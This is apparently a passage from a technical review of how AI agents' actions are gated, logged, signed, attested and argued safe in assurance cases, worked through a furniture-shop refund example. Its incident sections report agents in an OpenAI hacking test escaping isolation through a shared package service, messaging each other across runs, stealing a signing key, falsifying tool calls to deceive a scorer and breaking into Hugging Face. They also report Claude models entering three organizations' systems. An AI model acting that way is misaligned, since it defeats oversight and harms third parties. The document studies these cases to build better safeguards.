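The replays by Kekatos and colleagues avoid the cost and randomness of running live agents. They measure attacks caught and false alarms, but not whether an agent would have finished its task after a refusal. The five approval rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks. They did about as well on STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful one, flagging 347 (71.8%) of the harmful last steps.

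Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number, so an error in the monitoring program is unlikely. But the monitors all read the same translated log, so they would share any mistake in the translation. The researchers found such a mistake in their AgentDojo test. The translation program recognized approvals by looking for certain strings in tool names, including "ack" for "acknowledge", so it treated adding someone to Slack as an approval. This kept the rules from triggering for the rest of that run. Detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1% after they fixed this and a similar error.

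In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. Some of the early alarms may have been unrelated to the attack, since the rules fire on risky types of action and the user's own task can include such actions.

The false-alarm rate on AgentDojo was high, at 29.3%, and because it comes from only 123 harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Kekatos and colleagues consider this good enough for choosing runs for a person to review but not for blocking. For the banking tasks, they replaced a rule against all unapproved transfers with a more specific one against transfers to payees that had never appeared in the account's data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. If enforced, the more specific rule would still interrupt about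 a quarter of ordinary banking tasks.

The safeguards mostly cannot enforce rules about the text of a message. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records labelled safe or unsafe, the five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the harm in R-Judge comes from what the agent writes, such as bad advice or private information.

The benchmarks record too little to evaluate rules that span several steps. An approval matters only if the user gets a turn after the agent proposes an action. To see how often this happens, the researchers counted the approvals in the two attack collections and in 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs.

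| Collection | User messages per run, on average | Runs with an approval before the risky action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.00 | 0 |
| STAC | 2.61 | 0.6 |
| τ-bench | 7.08 | 52.5 |

In AgentDojo, the user states the task once and never writes again, so better logging could not add approvals. τ-bench has many approvals but no labelled attacks. A benchmark that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would allow a much fairer test.

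AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge also lack timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". Kekatos and colleagues tried rules of this kind on logs they wrote themselves, and the monitor gave the right verdicts. This shows that the language can express the rules, but the test didn't measure how many real attacks they would catch. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the approval it relies on, and the state of the data before and after.

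### Grading the evidence

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and graded nine main claims with GRADE, a method from medicine. As they apply it, a claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four problems: weak study methods, conflicting results, settings unlike real use, and too little data. At Very Low, the bottom level, the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

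The reviewers rated seven of the nine claims Very Low and two Moderate. The seven include the verifier tax, ProbGuard's early warnings and the 100% conformance of Agent-C and AgentSpec. The verifier-tax claim lost three levels because it rests on one study, one benchmark and figures without confidence intervals. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, but the reviewers started higher. If they had started at Low and made the same deductions, the two Moderate claims would also be Very Low.

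The two claims graded Moderate are of little use in choosing a control. One is that models write temporal-logic formulas that parse more than 90% of the time, and the other is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 cases. That benchmark dates from 2024, and the grades don't reflect a result's age. One of the claims graded Very Low, that models translate poorly into a planning language, is already outdated, as Rosa and colleagues showed by testing newer models.

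Dantas and colleagues report several weaknesses in their review. One person selected the studies and didn't keep the individual screening records. When three of the authors later repeated the search, their decisions agreed well, but they found only 13 of the 38 studies, and all three judged three of those 13 to be outside the review's scope. They also found 11 eligible papers that the review had missed, including those on GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent. The ratings apply to specific claims and the studies behind them, so the missing papers matter most for the review's broader statements that no existing system has a given capability.

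## Logs, signed records and incident reports from running systems

Benchmarks contain only the tasks that researchers chose, so evidence about how a safeguard handles a shop's actual customers has to come from records of its daily use. For example, the sofa customer might complain to an ombudsman, who would want to check the refusal without relying on the shop's account of it.

### What a decision record must contain

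To re-run a verdict, the ombudsman needs the call the agent proposed, the facts the gate used and their source, and the policy version in force at the time. He then compares his result with the recorded verdict and reason. He also needs to know what the payment service did afterwards, because the gate's verdict doesn't prove that the shop paid. Suppose the shop's log has these three entries.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
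|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed call | Refund $2,000 on order 118 | Refund $1,400 on order 240 | Refund $2,000 on order 118 |
| Facts consulted | No approval in the approvals database | No approval in the approvals database | Approval A52 in the approvals database |
| Policy version | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Verdict | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Reason | Above $1,000 without approval | Within the limit of $10,000 | Approved |
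| Executed | Nothing | $1,400 paid | $2,000 paid |

An employee had mistyped the limit in version 5 as $10,000, and the shop corrected it in version 6. The ombudsman can tell from the log that the gate applied version 5 correctly in entry 2 and that the rule itself was wrong. If the log left out the version, he would re-run entry 2 under the current rules, get a refusal, and wrongly blame the gate.

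*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, requires most of these fields, as well as the identities of the user, the agent and anyone who approved the call. It lists the policy that matched but not the policy's version, which an implementer should add.

He and Yu give a more compact format for their prototype. The entry for step `t` is

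`C(t) = ⟨i, J, E, a, H(c), H(C(t−1))⟩`

Here `i` is the proposed action, `J` is the model's justification, `E` is the verdict, `a` is the executed action, and `c` is a snapshot of the data the check used. `H` is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code. The entry holds only this code for the snapshot, so nobody can replay the decision unless the company also keeps the snapshot.

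Replaying a logged decision works well when the gate runs formal rules. If a judge model made the decision, the operator would have to keep the exact model, prompt and settings, and the verdict could still vary.

### Hash chains

The log is of little use to the ombudsman if the shop can rewrite it before he arrives. A good hash function gives different texts different codes, in the sense that nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also covers the previous code:

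```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
h3 = H(entry 3, h2)
```

If an employee later adds an approval to entry 2, the edited entry no longer produces the stored `h2`, so the ombudsman can detect the change. But an employee who controls the whole log can recompute `h2` and `h3` to make the chain consistent again. He can also delete entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. To catch either change, someone outside the shop must already hold `h3`. The shop could send its latest code to the ombudsman every night.

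The ombudsman then has to trust the hash function and whoever keeps the outside copy. The computation takes little time. He and Yu's prototype added 12.4 milliseconds for the policy check and the record together. A chain can't show that an entry was true when the shop wrote it, or that every refund has an entry. He and Yu assume that every change to the system passes through their check. If a change bypasses it, even an intact chain can omit a payment.

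### Signed receipts

A digital signature shows which key was used to sign a record and that nobody has altered the record since. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, an open specification that Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, has implemented. A registry issues each agent a signed passport that lists its permitted actions and limits. Before each tool call, the software around the model sends the call to a policy engine, which checks it against the passport and the rules for that type of action. In the paper's refund example, the engine refuses any amount above the passport's limit and returns the code `oap.limit_exceeded`. The engine then signs a record of the agent, tool, arguments, verdict and time, and the records for each agent form a hash chain.

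For entry 1, the shop could give the ombudsman a signed refusal with a readable reason. Entry 3 would be harder because the specification has an "escalate" verdict for calls that need approval, but the implementation did not yet support it when Uchibeke wrote. The last field he lists is the verdict, so a signed record of entry 2 would show that the engine allowed a $1,400 refund but not whether the shop paid it.

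The engine took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding network time, and signing took about 10 of those. It writes the log entry after returning the verdict, so a crash between the two could presumably leave an executed action without an entry. Uchibeke also notes that the scheme assumes the software around the agent calls the engine every time, the engine works as specified, and nobody has stolen the signing key.

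APort's public challenge shows that a valid signature is little evidence of a good rule. Participants tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest level. At the easiest level, where the policy was permissive, the engine allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it, and 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. The system is designed to produce a correctly signed record for each of those 581 verdicts. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, but Uchibeke describes that policy as granting no capabilities and setting a $0 limit, so any working gate would have achieved the same result.

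The reliability of a signed record also depends on who holds the signing key. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares several receipt schemes, including Agent Receipts, in which the platform that runs the agent signs the records. The operator can therefore sign false entries. The paper proposes that the receiver of an action attest to it instead. In the shop's case, the payment service would sign a statement that it received a request for $2,000, and the ombudsman could compare this with the shop's log. The shop could then falsify the amount only with the payment service's help.

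Another gap is that the Open Agent Passport authenticates the agent but not the human who sent each message, according to *aiAuthZ* (2026). The paper's own system ties every message to its sender and blocks impersonation attempts that a check on the action alone would miss. For entry 3, the ombudsman would want similar evidence that a supervisor created approval A52.

### Attestation by protected hardware

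A signature doesn't show which program reached the verdict. The shop could advertise a well-known open-source guardrail and quietly run a weaker one. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's owner. Their method has four steps:

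1. The developer puts the public guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in the protected area.
2. The platform computes a hash `m` of the wrapper. The developer then loads the private agent, which `m` does not cover.
3. When a user sends input `x` and the agent produces response `r`, the platform signs a document that contains `m` and the code `d = H(x, r)`.
4. The user computes `m` from the published code and `d` from the conversation, then checks both, along with the platform's signature.

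A match shows that this guardrail program handled this input and response, without the developer having to reveal the agent. The researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times, and the user's check caught every change.

The user has to trust the platform instead of the developer. In the prototype, that meant trusting AWS to measure the program correctly and protect its keys. The prototype also called the guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, through an outside service. The document therefore proves that the wrapper sent the text to that service, but the user has to trust that the service ran Llama Guard.

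Running inside the protected area made the guardrails and responses 25–38% slower, and each signed document added about 100 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 instead of $7.50 over 30 days, because the protected area needs much more memory. A shop that handles refunds could easily afford this.

The proof doesn't show that the guardrail works well. In the researchers' test, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A user would still receive a valid proof each time it missed something. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can also study it and look for harmful responses that pass. Jin and colleagues say nobody should advertise their method as a proof of safety.

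Attestation would be more informative for the shop's refund gate than for Llama Guard, because the ombudsman can read a few lines of Cedar and judge whether the rule is right, but he can't judge Llama Guard by reading its weights. Uchibeke also suggests that protected hardware could make it safer to assume that the software around the agent calls the policy engine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data it used. The shop could prove that its rules allow entry 3 without giving the ombudsman the customer's name or the rest of the approvals database. He would have to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, but not the shop or a hardware manufacturer.

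The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce such proofs. Jin and colleagues describe it as prohibitive for establishing properties of AI models, though they don't measure it. It grows with the size of the computation being proved, so a proof about a refund rule should be far more practical than one about a judge model with billions of parameters. Like the solver's proofs, either proof would still be valid if a supervisor had entered approval A52 for the wrong order.

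### The links that logs leave out

All four techniques protect or prove individual records. To understand why a run went wrong, an investigator also needs to know how those records are connected. In their survey of how researchers record runs, Wang and colleagues represent a run as a graph. Each point is either a piece of evidence, such as a message or tool result, or a step, such as a tool call. The connections show which items supported, contradicted, produced or triggered others.

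The survey distinguishes evidence that supports a decision from events that merely influence it. The sofa customer's story about a manager may well have caused the agent to request the refund, but it doesn't justify paying it. A plain log lists the story and the request in order but doesn't record whether the story caused the request or justified the refund.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found few systems that use such detailed records for several purposes, such as safety checks and debugging. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain of connections. They also found few reports of logs with tamper protection or attestation, and they treat the history of an agent's stored memories and the links between several agents as open problems. The shop would face the memory problem if its agent stored "manager approved order 118" on Monday and relied on that note on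 Friday, when nobody could trace its source.

These findings describe published research, and companies may keep better records than they publish. The survey also covers a curated selection of works, which the researchers coded without an independent check. But they marked the 17 works that had not been peer reviewed, and they advise more caution about the evidence on runtime enforcement and monitoring, where many of these works fall.

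### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a longer analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

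OpenAI relied on an isolated test environment and had switched off some other safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet connection and installed software through an internal package service. OpenAI acknowledges that this "proved insufficient", because agents could reach and exploit shared services that had their own connections. The designers had also meant each run to be separate, but agents in different runs used the same package service and began leaving each other messages there. Both failures were gaps in coverage. The network block refused direct connections but did not cover every path, just as the shop's gate does not cover a script that contacts the payment service.

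| Date (2026) | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet through the package service | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to the hacking test and advise that stopping the test isn't necessary |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the package service | They take it offline, rebuild it with new restrictions, and resume testing on 7 July |
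| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Not detected |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Not detected |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the test within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in | It informs Hugging Face |

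Agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days before the alert on 19 July, and the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. A tamper-proof log would not have fixed this, because the responders in June had correctly identified the improvised message board and its connection to the test but let the test continue. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board even after the July outage.

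OpenAI used the logs to reconstruct a sequence of events timed to the minute, starting with a file that an agent wrote on 20 April. It connected its agents to the break-in by comparing records with Hugging Face. Credentials in the agents' saved files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and an OpenAI server name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. This is a good practical reason for the receiver of an action to keep its own records.

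On 13 July, agents in the same incident stole the key that the package service used to sign its access tokens, and the service then accepted a forged token. That key did not protect a log, but signed records also depend on a key staying secret, and the theft shows that agents may be able to steal such keys. The key for a safeguard's records should therefore be stored somewhere inaccessible from the agent's environment.

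OpenAI also used the saved runs to test safeguards that had been off during the incident. In preliminary experiments, the model that reviews tool calls in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI says that the monitor it has since deployed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These tests give some evidence about detection, but OpenAI ran them knowing what had happened, and the report gives no false-alarm rate for them. An alert would also have gone to people who had already seen one in June and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which is probably a more important change than the monitor.

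### What the transcripts could establish

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much work it takes to draw conclusions from such records. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimated that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

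To check for missing records, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, partly because the agents' environments had been reset. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The shop's ombudsman could run a similar test by picking random payments from the bank statement and looking for each one in the log.

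METR found that agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, so those transcripts did not match what had actually run. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings. One possibility is that OpenAI's logs correctly stored what the agent submitted and received, while a different command ran on the machine. The log would then be intact but wrong about the outcome, and a hash chain would preserve the error. A record of what was executed should therefore come from a part of the system that the agent can't alter.

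METR and OpenAI also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their test tasks. METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had concluded that their own tasks were impossible. Both relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. It is more persuasive than usual here because the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, which they would be unlikely to do if they were inventing reasons to make their actions look acceptable.

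No person could read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, with about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed some falsified tool calls, including some by the agent that started the main message board, and its analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no example of deliberate deception by the model but says it could not rule it out.

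The investigation's conclusions depend partly on trusting OpenAI, which selected and supplied the transcripts, set the period under review, and could redact non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. METR did not check OpenAI's claims about what its safeguards would have caught, because their effectiveness was outside the agreed scope.

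### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests in a third party's environment and then gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had assumed the tests were simulations, but the environment was misconfigured. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the models made the same false assumption and treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

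The earliest incident dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed it for about three months. The review began on 23 July and identified all three incidents by the next day, using evidence already in the transcripts. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on the first day of the review and informed the organizations on 27 July. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusion. The receiving organization's records helped solve the Hugging Face case, but such records would probably not have prompted an investigation in these two cases.

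OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, reports that Anthropic responded by temporarily halting AI training, strengthening its security procedures and making organizational changes. The entry attributes the breaches to the misconfigured environments. A simple test that tried to reach an outside address from the environment before each run might have caught this mistake, which no proof about a policy would have caught.

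### What incident reports leave out

Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the total number of runs examined. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six that were affected, or about one in 23,500. That rate depends on the review having found every case, and it applies to hacking tests in particular environments, so the shop can't use it to estimate how often its refund agent will misbehave.

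Most reports don't provide even that much. OpenAI's report covers the runs that led to the break-in and mentions a few occasions when controls worked, such as a refused connection on 9 July that the agent soon got around. It doesn't give the number of times the same controls stopped an agent that then gave up. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the isolation failed in one in ten attempts or one in a million. A company could collect such figures with a gate that signs every verdict, including refusals, but someone would have to check that the refusals were correct.

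The published cases are also a selected sample. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and outside researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. It admits to a conflict of interest, because a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators again. Disclosure is also rare in the wider industry. He and Yu cite a 2025 index in which 25 of 30 deployed agent systems had no published results from internal safety tests. A company that has reported no incidents may have better controls than Anthropic, or it may not have searched its transcripts.

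## From single controls to a claim about the whole system

The shop now has a fair amount of evidence about its refund gate, including a solver's result for the rules, AWS's proofs about Cedar, and a log that an ombudsman can check. Each item supports a claim about one part of the system. The shop's owner wants to know whether the agent will pay out money it shouldn't, and answering that requires an argument that connects these claims to the behavior of the whole system.

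### Building an assurance case

Engineers have written such arguments for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants for decades. They call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits a safety case to a given context, so a case for the furniture shop's agent doesn't cover the same agent in a bank. When Anthropic sketched safety cases for its own models in 2024, it judged that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible, so it aimed for a clear argument that others can check.

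*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three elements. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing. Evidence is a result or document that establishes facts, such as a test report or a proof. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose the shop claims that every refund call goes through the gate, and its evidence is that 500 attempts to reach the payment service by other routes all failed. The argument has to explain why 500 attempts are enough, perhaps because only twelve machines could open a connection and the testers tried every one.

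Engineers often draw the case as a tree. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) describes the most common notation, in which the top claim branches into narrower claims and each branch ends in evidence. Assumptions have their own boxes, and a small diamond marks any claim that is not yet fully supported.

The shop's top claim could be that the current version of the agent never pays more than $1,000 in total on an order without a supervisor's approval. This claim could fail in five ways: a payment could bypass the gate, the gate could work from outdated records, the rule could be wrong, the gate could misapply the rule, or the payment service could pay a different amount than the gate allowed. If the shop can exclude all five, the top claim follows.

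| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund call passes the gate | Attempts by other routes fail, and the bank statement matches the gate's log | Nobody adds a route or shares the payment key |
| The record is current | The gate reads the approval and the running total when the call arrives | Supervisors enter and cancel approvals promptly, and no other refund on the order is in progress |
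| The rule is right | A solver finds no difference between the rule and the boundary, and a manager has decided the borderline cases | The manager's decisions reflect the shop's policy |
| The gate applies the rule correctly | Proofs about Cedar's formal model and random tests of the running code | The tests would have exposed any difference that matters |
| The service pays what the gate allowed | Receipts from the payment service | Both systems use the same currency |

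The assumption that no other refund on the order is in progress could easily be false. Suppose two copies of the agent each request $700 for the sofa at the same moment. If the gate reads the running total for both requests before either payment goes through, it finds $0 twice and allows both. The earlier proof that the total never exceeds $1,000 relies on the monitor handling one request at a time. The shop can ensure this by locking the order until the first payment finishes.

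A defeater is a reason to doubt the case, and Yu and colleagues describe two kinds. A rebuttal is an argument against a claim, such as one based on a bank statement that shows an unapproved payment of $1,400. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the shop tested the routes to the payment service before it connected a new shipping tool, that test no longer supports the claim.

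### Four checks on 456 telecom runs

The shop's case has one top claim, but most agents have to follow many rules at once. Huang, whose rule about ended phone contracts came up earlier, combined several kinds of evidence about one such agent, using 456 published runs from τ²-bench (four attempts at each of 114 telecom tasks). The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The overlap between the checks is more informative.

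The checks drew on twenty rules extracted from the company's policy, each covering what the agent must do in a certain situation. After a human audit led to repairs in two of the rules, Huang added the checks one at a time.

| Check | What it looks for | Runs flagged | Total flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | A wrong final result | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | A broken rule anywhere in the log | 338 | 391 |
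| Support check | An action or claim that the agent's own information doesn't support | 117 | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Patterns typical of runs that fail | 183 | 407 |

These counts leave out the rule against mixing text and a tool call in a single message, because the agent broke it in 452 runs. The rule checker's most serious finding was that the agent restored lines whose contracts had ended. It did so in 30 of the 32 runs in which it had received a record showing that the contract had ended, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes.

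The support check consists of two simple programs. The first checks that a diagnostic came back healthy after the agent's last change and before the agent told the customer that the fault was gone. Of 181 such announcements, 123 failed. The second checks that a reading showed the customer had run out of data before the agent sold more. In one run, the agent read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB, told him he had plenty left, and then charged him $2 for another gigabyte. The agent broke no rule, because it had checked his usage and the price, and the top-up was below the limit.

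Huang trained the monitor on the benchmark's scores, so it mostly reproduces them. It flagged 161 of the 231 failed runs, compared with about 93 expected if the monitor and the benchmark were unrelated. It flagged none of the 30 forbidden restorations. When Huang trained it on those violations instead, it caught 22 of them, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false. Huang counts two sources that share labels as one piece of evidence, which is a good rule for any assurance case.

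The last six runs in the total, which only the monitor flagged, deserve less weight than the rest. The monitor predicts failure on the benchmark, and all six runs passed it, so by that standard these alarms were false. Huang had set the monitor's threshold to permit up to 10% false alarms. It seems safer to say that 401 runs had an identified problem and six had an unexplained warning.

Huang also replayed the recorded restoration calls through a gate for the ended-contract rule, and the gate refused all 30. The replay added no runs, so the evidence about the original agent is still a count of 30 violations, but an agent with the gate installed cannot break the rule as long as the gate's assumptions hold. Nobody ran the gated system, so its behaviour after a refusal is unknown, and the verifier-tax study is a reason not to assume that it would recover well.

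### The ledger and the unflagged runs

Huang records the results in a ledger. Each entry names the system, the requirement, the situations where the requirement applies, and the standard the evidence has to meet. He uses three standards. An exact claim holds in every run of the system under stated assumptions. A suite claim holds in a named set of test runs. A risk claim puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation, at a stated confidence, for a named population of tasks.

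An entry is established if the evidence meets its standard. It is addressed but not established if a method in use could support it and the evidence falls short, for example because a check found a violation. It is unaddressed if no method in use could support it.

| Requirement | System | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven of the rules | Recorded agent | Established for the 456 runs | No violations |
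| The other thirteen, including the ended-contract rule | Recorded agent | Addressed, not established | At least one violation of each |
| The ended-contract rule | Gated agent | Established, under the gate's assumptions | The gate refuses every forbidden call |
| The other nineteen rules | Gated agent | Addressed, not established | Nobody ran this agent |
| A limit on the probability of breaking any rule | Either | Unaddressed | No method in use estimates it |
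| No restoration after the true end of a contract | Either | Unaddressed | No source gives the true date |

"Established for the 456 runs" is a weak standard, requiring only that the rule applied at least once and that the agent never broke it. The rule about checking a customer's usage before selling data met this standard, and the agent followed that rule even in the run with the pointless $2 top-up.

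In the ledger, evidence from one system also can't support a claim about another without an argument that it transfers. For example, a vendor that proves a rule on a gated agent and measures everything else on an ungated one can't combine the two results into a claim about either agent without such an argument.

None of the four checks flagged the remaining 49 runs, but this is not evidence that the agent complied in them. The benchmark's scoring and the rule checker had left 65 runs unflagged, and the support check then found problems in ten of those. A fifth check, perhaps for bad advice, might find more among the 49. Huang describes a failure that could pass every check he used, in which somebody misleads the agent by choosing which true facts to give it. The agent breaks no rule, and its actions follow from what it has read. Learning more about the 49 runs would take an independent audit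 or a check for a new kind of failure.

### Adding up risks

When the shop can't exclude a failure, it may still be able to limit how often it happens. Suppose it has evidence that, for each request for a large refund, the chance of a payment bypassing the gate is at most 0.1%, the chance of an outdated record is at most 0.5%, and the chance of a wrong amount is at most 0.2%. For any two events A and B,

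`P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)`

The same reasoning works for any number of events, so the chance that at least one of the three failures occurs is at most 0.8%, whether or not they tend to occur together. A control with an exact proof adds zero to the sum as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Similarly, if the shop has 99% confidence in each limit, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 3%, so it can have at least 97% confidence in the total.

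Limits from testing are often higher than people expect. In Huang's data, the agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message. If the true violation rate were `p`, the chance of seeing no violations in 114 independent tasks would be `(1 − p)^114`. Setting this to 5% gives

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 0.026`

An agent that broke the rule in 2.6% of tasks would still produce a clean record on 114 tasks about one time in twenty. Huang counts the 114 tasks, not the 456 runs, because four attempts at the same task resemble each other. Treating all the runs as independent would lower the upper limit on the violation rate to 0.66%, which he calls optimistic. For a shop with 10,000 conversations a year, a rate of 2.6% would mean 260 violations a year. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need a clean record on about 3,000 independent tasks that resemble its real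 ones.

Adding such limits together quickly becomes useless. Suppose an agent follows all twenty rules of a policy in 114 independent tasks. For 95% confidence in the sum of the twenty limits, each limit needs 99.75% confidence, which raises it from 2.6% to about 5.1%. The sum is then more than 100%. A tester can avoid this by treating "the agent broke any of the rules" as a single event. Because that event never occurred in the 114 tasks, the 2.6% limit applies to the whole policy. The limits only need to be added when the evidence about different failures comes from different tests.

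A limit on failed tasks is also no limit on broken rules. Let `V` be a run in which the agent breaks a rule and `F` a run that the benchmark scores as a failure. Then

`P(V) = P(V and F) + P(V and not F) ≤ P(F) + P(V and not F)`

A low failure rate keeps `P(F)` small, but it doesn't limit the last term, which covers violations in runs that score as successes. An agent could pass every run and break a rule in each one. The telecom agent broke at least one of the nineteen rules in 160 of the 225 runs that the benchmark passed. The shop could miss violations in the same way if it judged its agent on customer satisfaction, because an agent that pays everyone would score very well.

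### Chaining guarantees across three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose a more ambitious way to reach a claim about a whole system. Huang is one of the co-authors. They argue that no single guardrail can certify that an agent is safe, because some of the necessary information doesn't exist until the agent acts. They propose three layers of checks:

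- The user layer compares the agent's plan with the request, the rules and the user's permissions before anything happens.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones for which the system has been certified.
- The functional layer controls each movement or action while it happens.

In one example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The user layer rejects a plan that would disturb residents during rest periods. The operational layer blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

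Each layer has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee, and the guarantee holds with some probability. The user layer's guarantee supplies the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee supplies the functional layer's. If `U`, `O` and `F` mean that each layer's guarantee holds, the chain rule of probability gives

`P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)`

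With the paper's illustrative figures, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. The formula is exact, but it requires measuring how well each layer works on the cases that the earlier layers let through. If the shop or the robot's maker knows only the overall rates (0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 in the paper), it can add the failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% to show that the system is safe in at least 77% of runs. Neither result would be acceptable for a robot in a care home, but Bensalem and colleagues chose the input rates to show the method.

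One of the paper's other formulas is wrong. It starts from the 77% and adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, at 2% per pair, to get a lower bound of 83%. But the exact calculation from the same figures gives 82.6%, and a lower bound can't exceed the exact value. Adding back every pair counts the runs in which all three layers fail too many times, so 83% is really an upper bound. The 85.7% doesn't fit these figures either. If the user and operational layers failed together in 2% of runs, both would hold in 87%, but the chain uses 0.95 × 0.94, or 89.3%. These mistakes don't affect the chain rule or the 77%, but they show how easily a precise-looking figure for the whole system can be wrong.

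Like Huang's result on what a checker needs, the claim that exactly three layers are necessary rests on the fact that nobody can verify something before the information about it arrives. The claim is weaker than that fact, because the proof treats one program that checks at three different times as three layers with hidden boundaries, which makes the claim almost impossible to refute. The functional layer is also designed for machines that move. A refund agent needs a check on the call, current records and a receipt for the payment, and it matters little whether the shop counts these as two layers or three.

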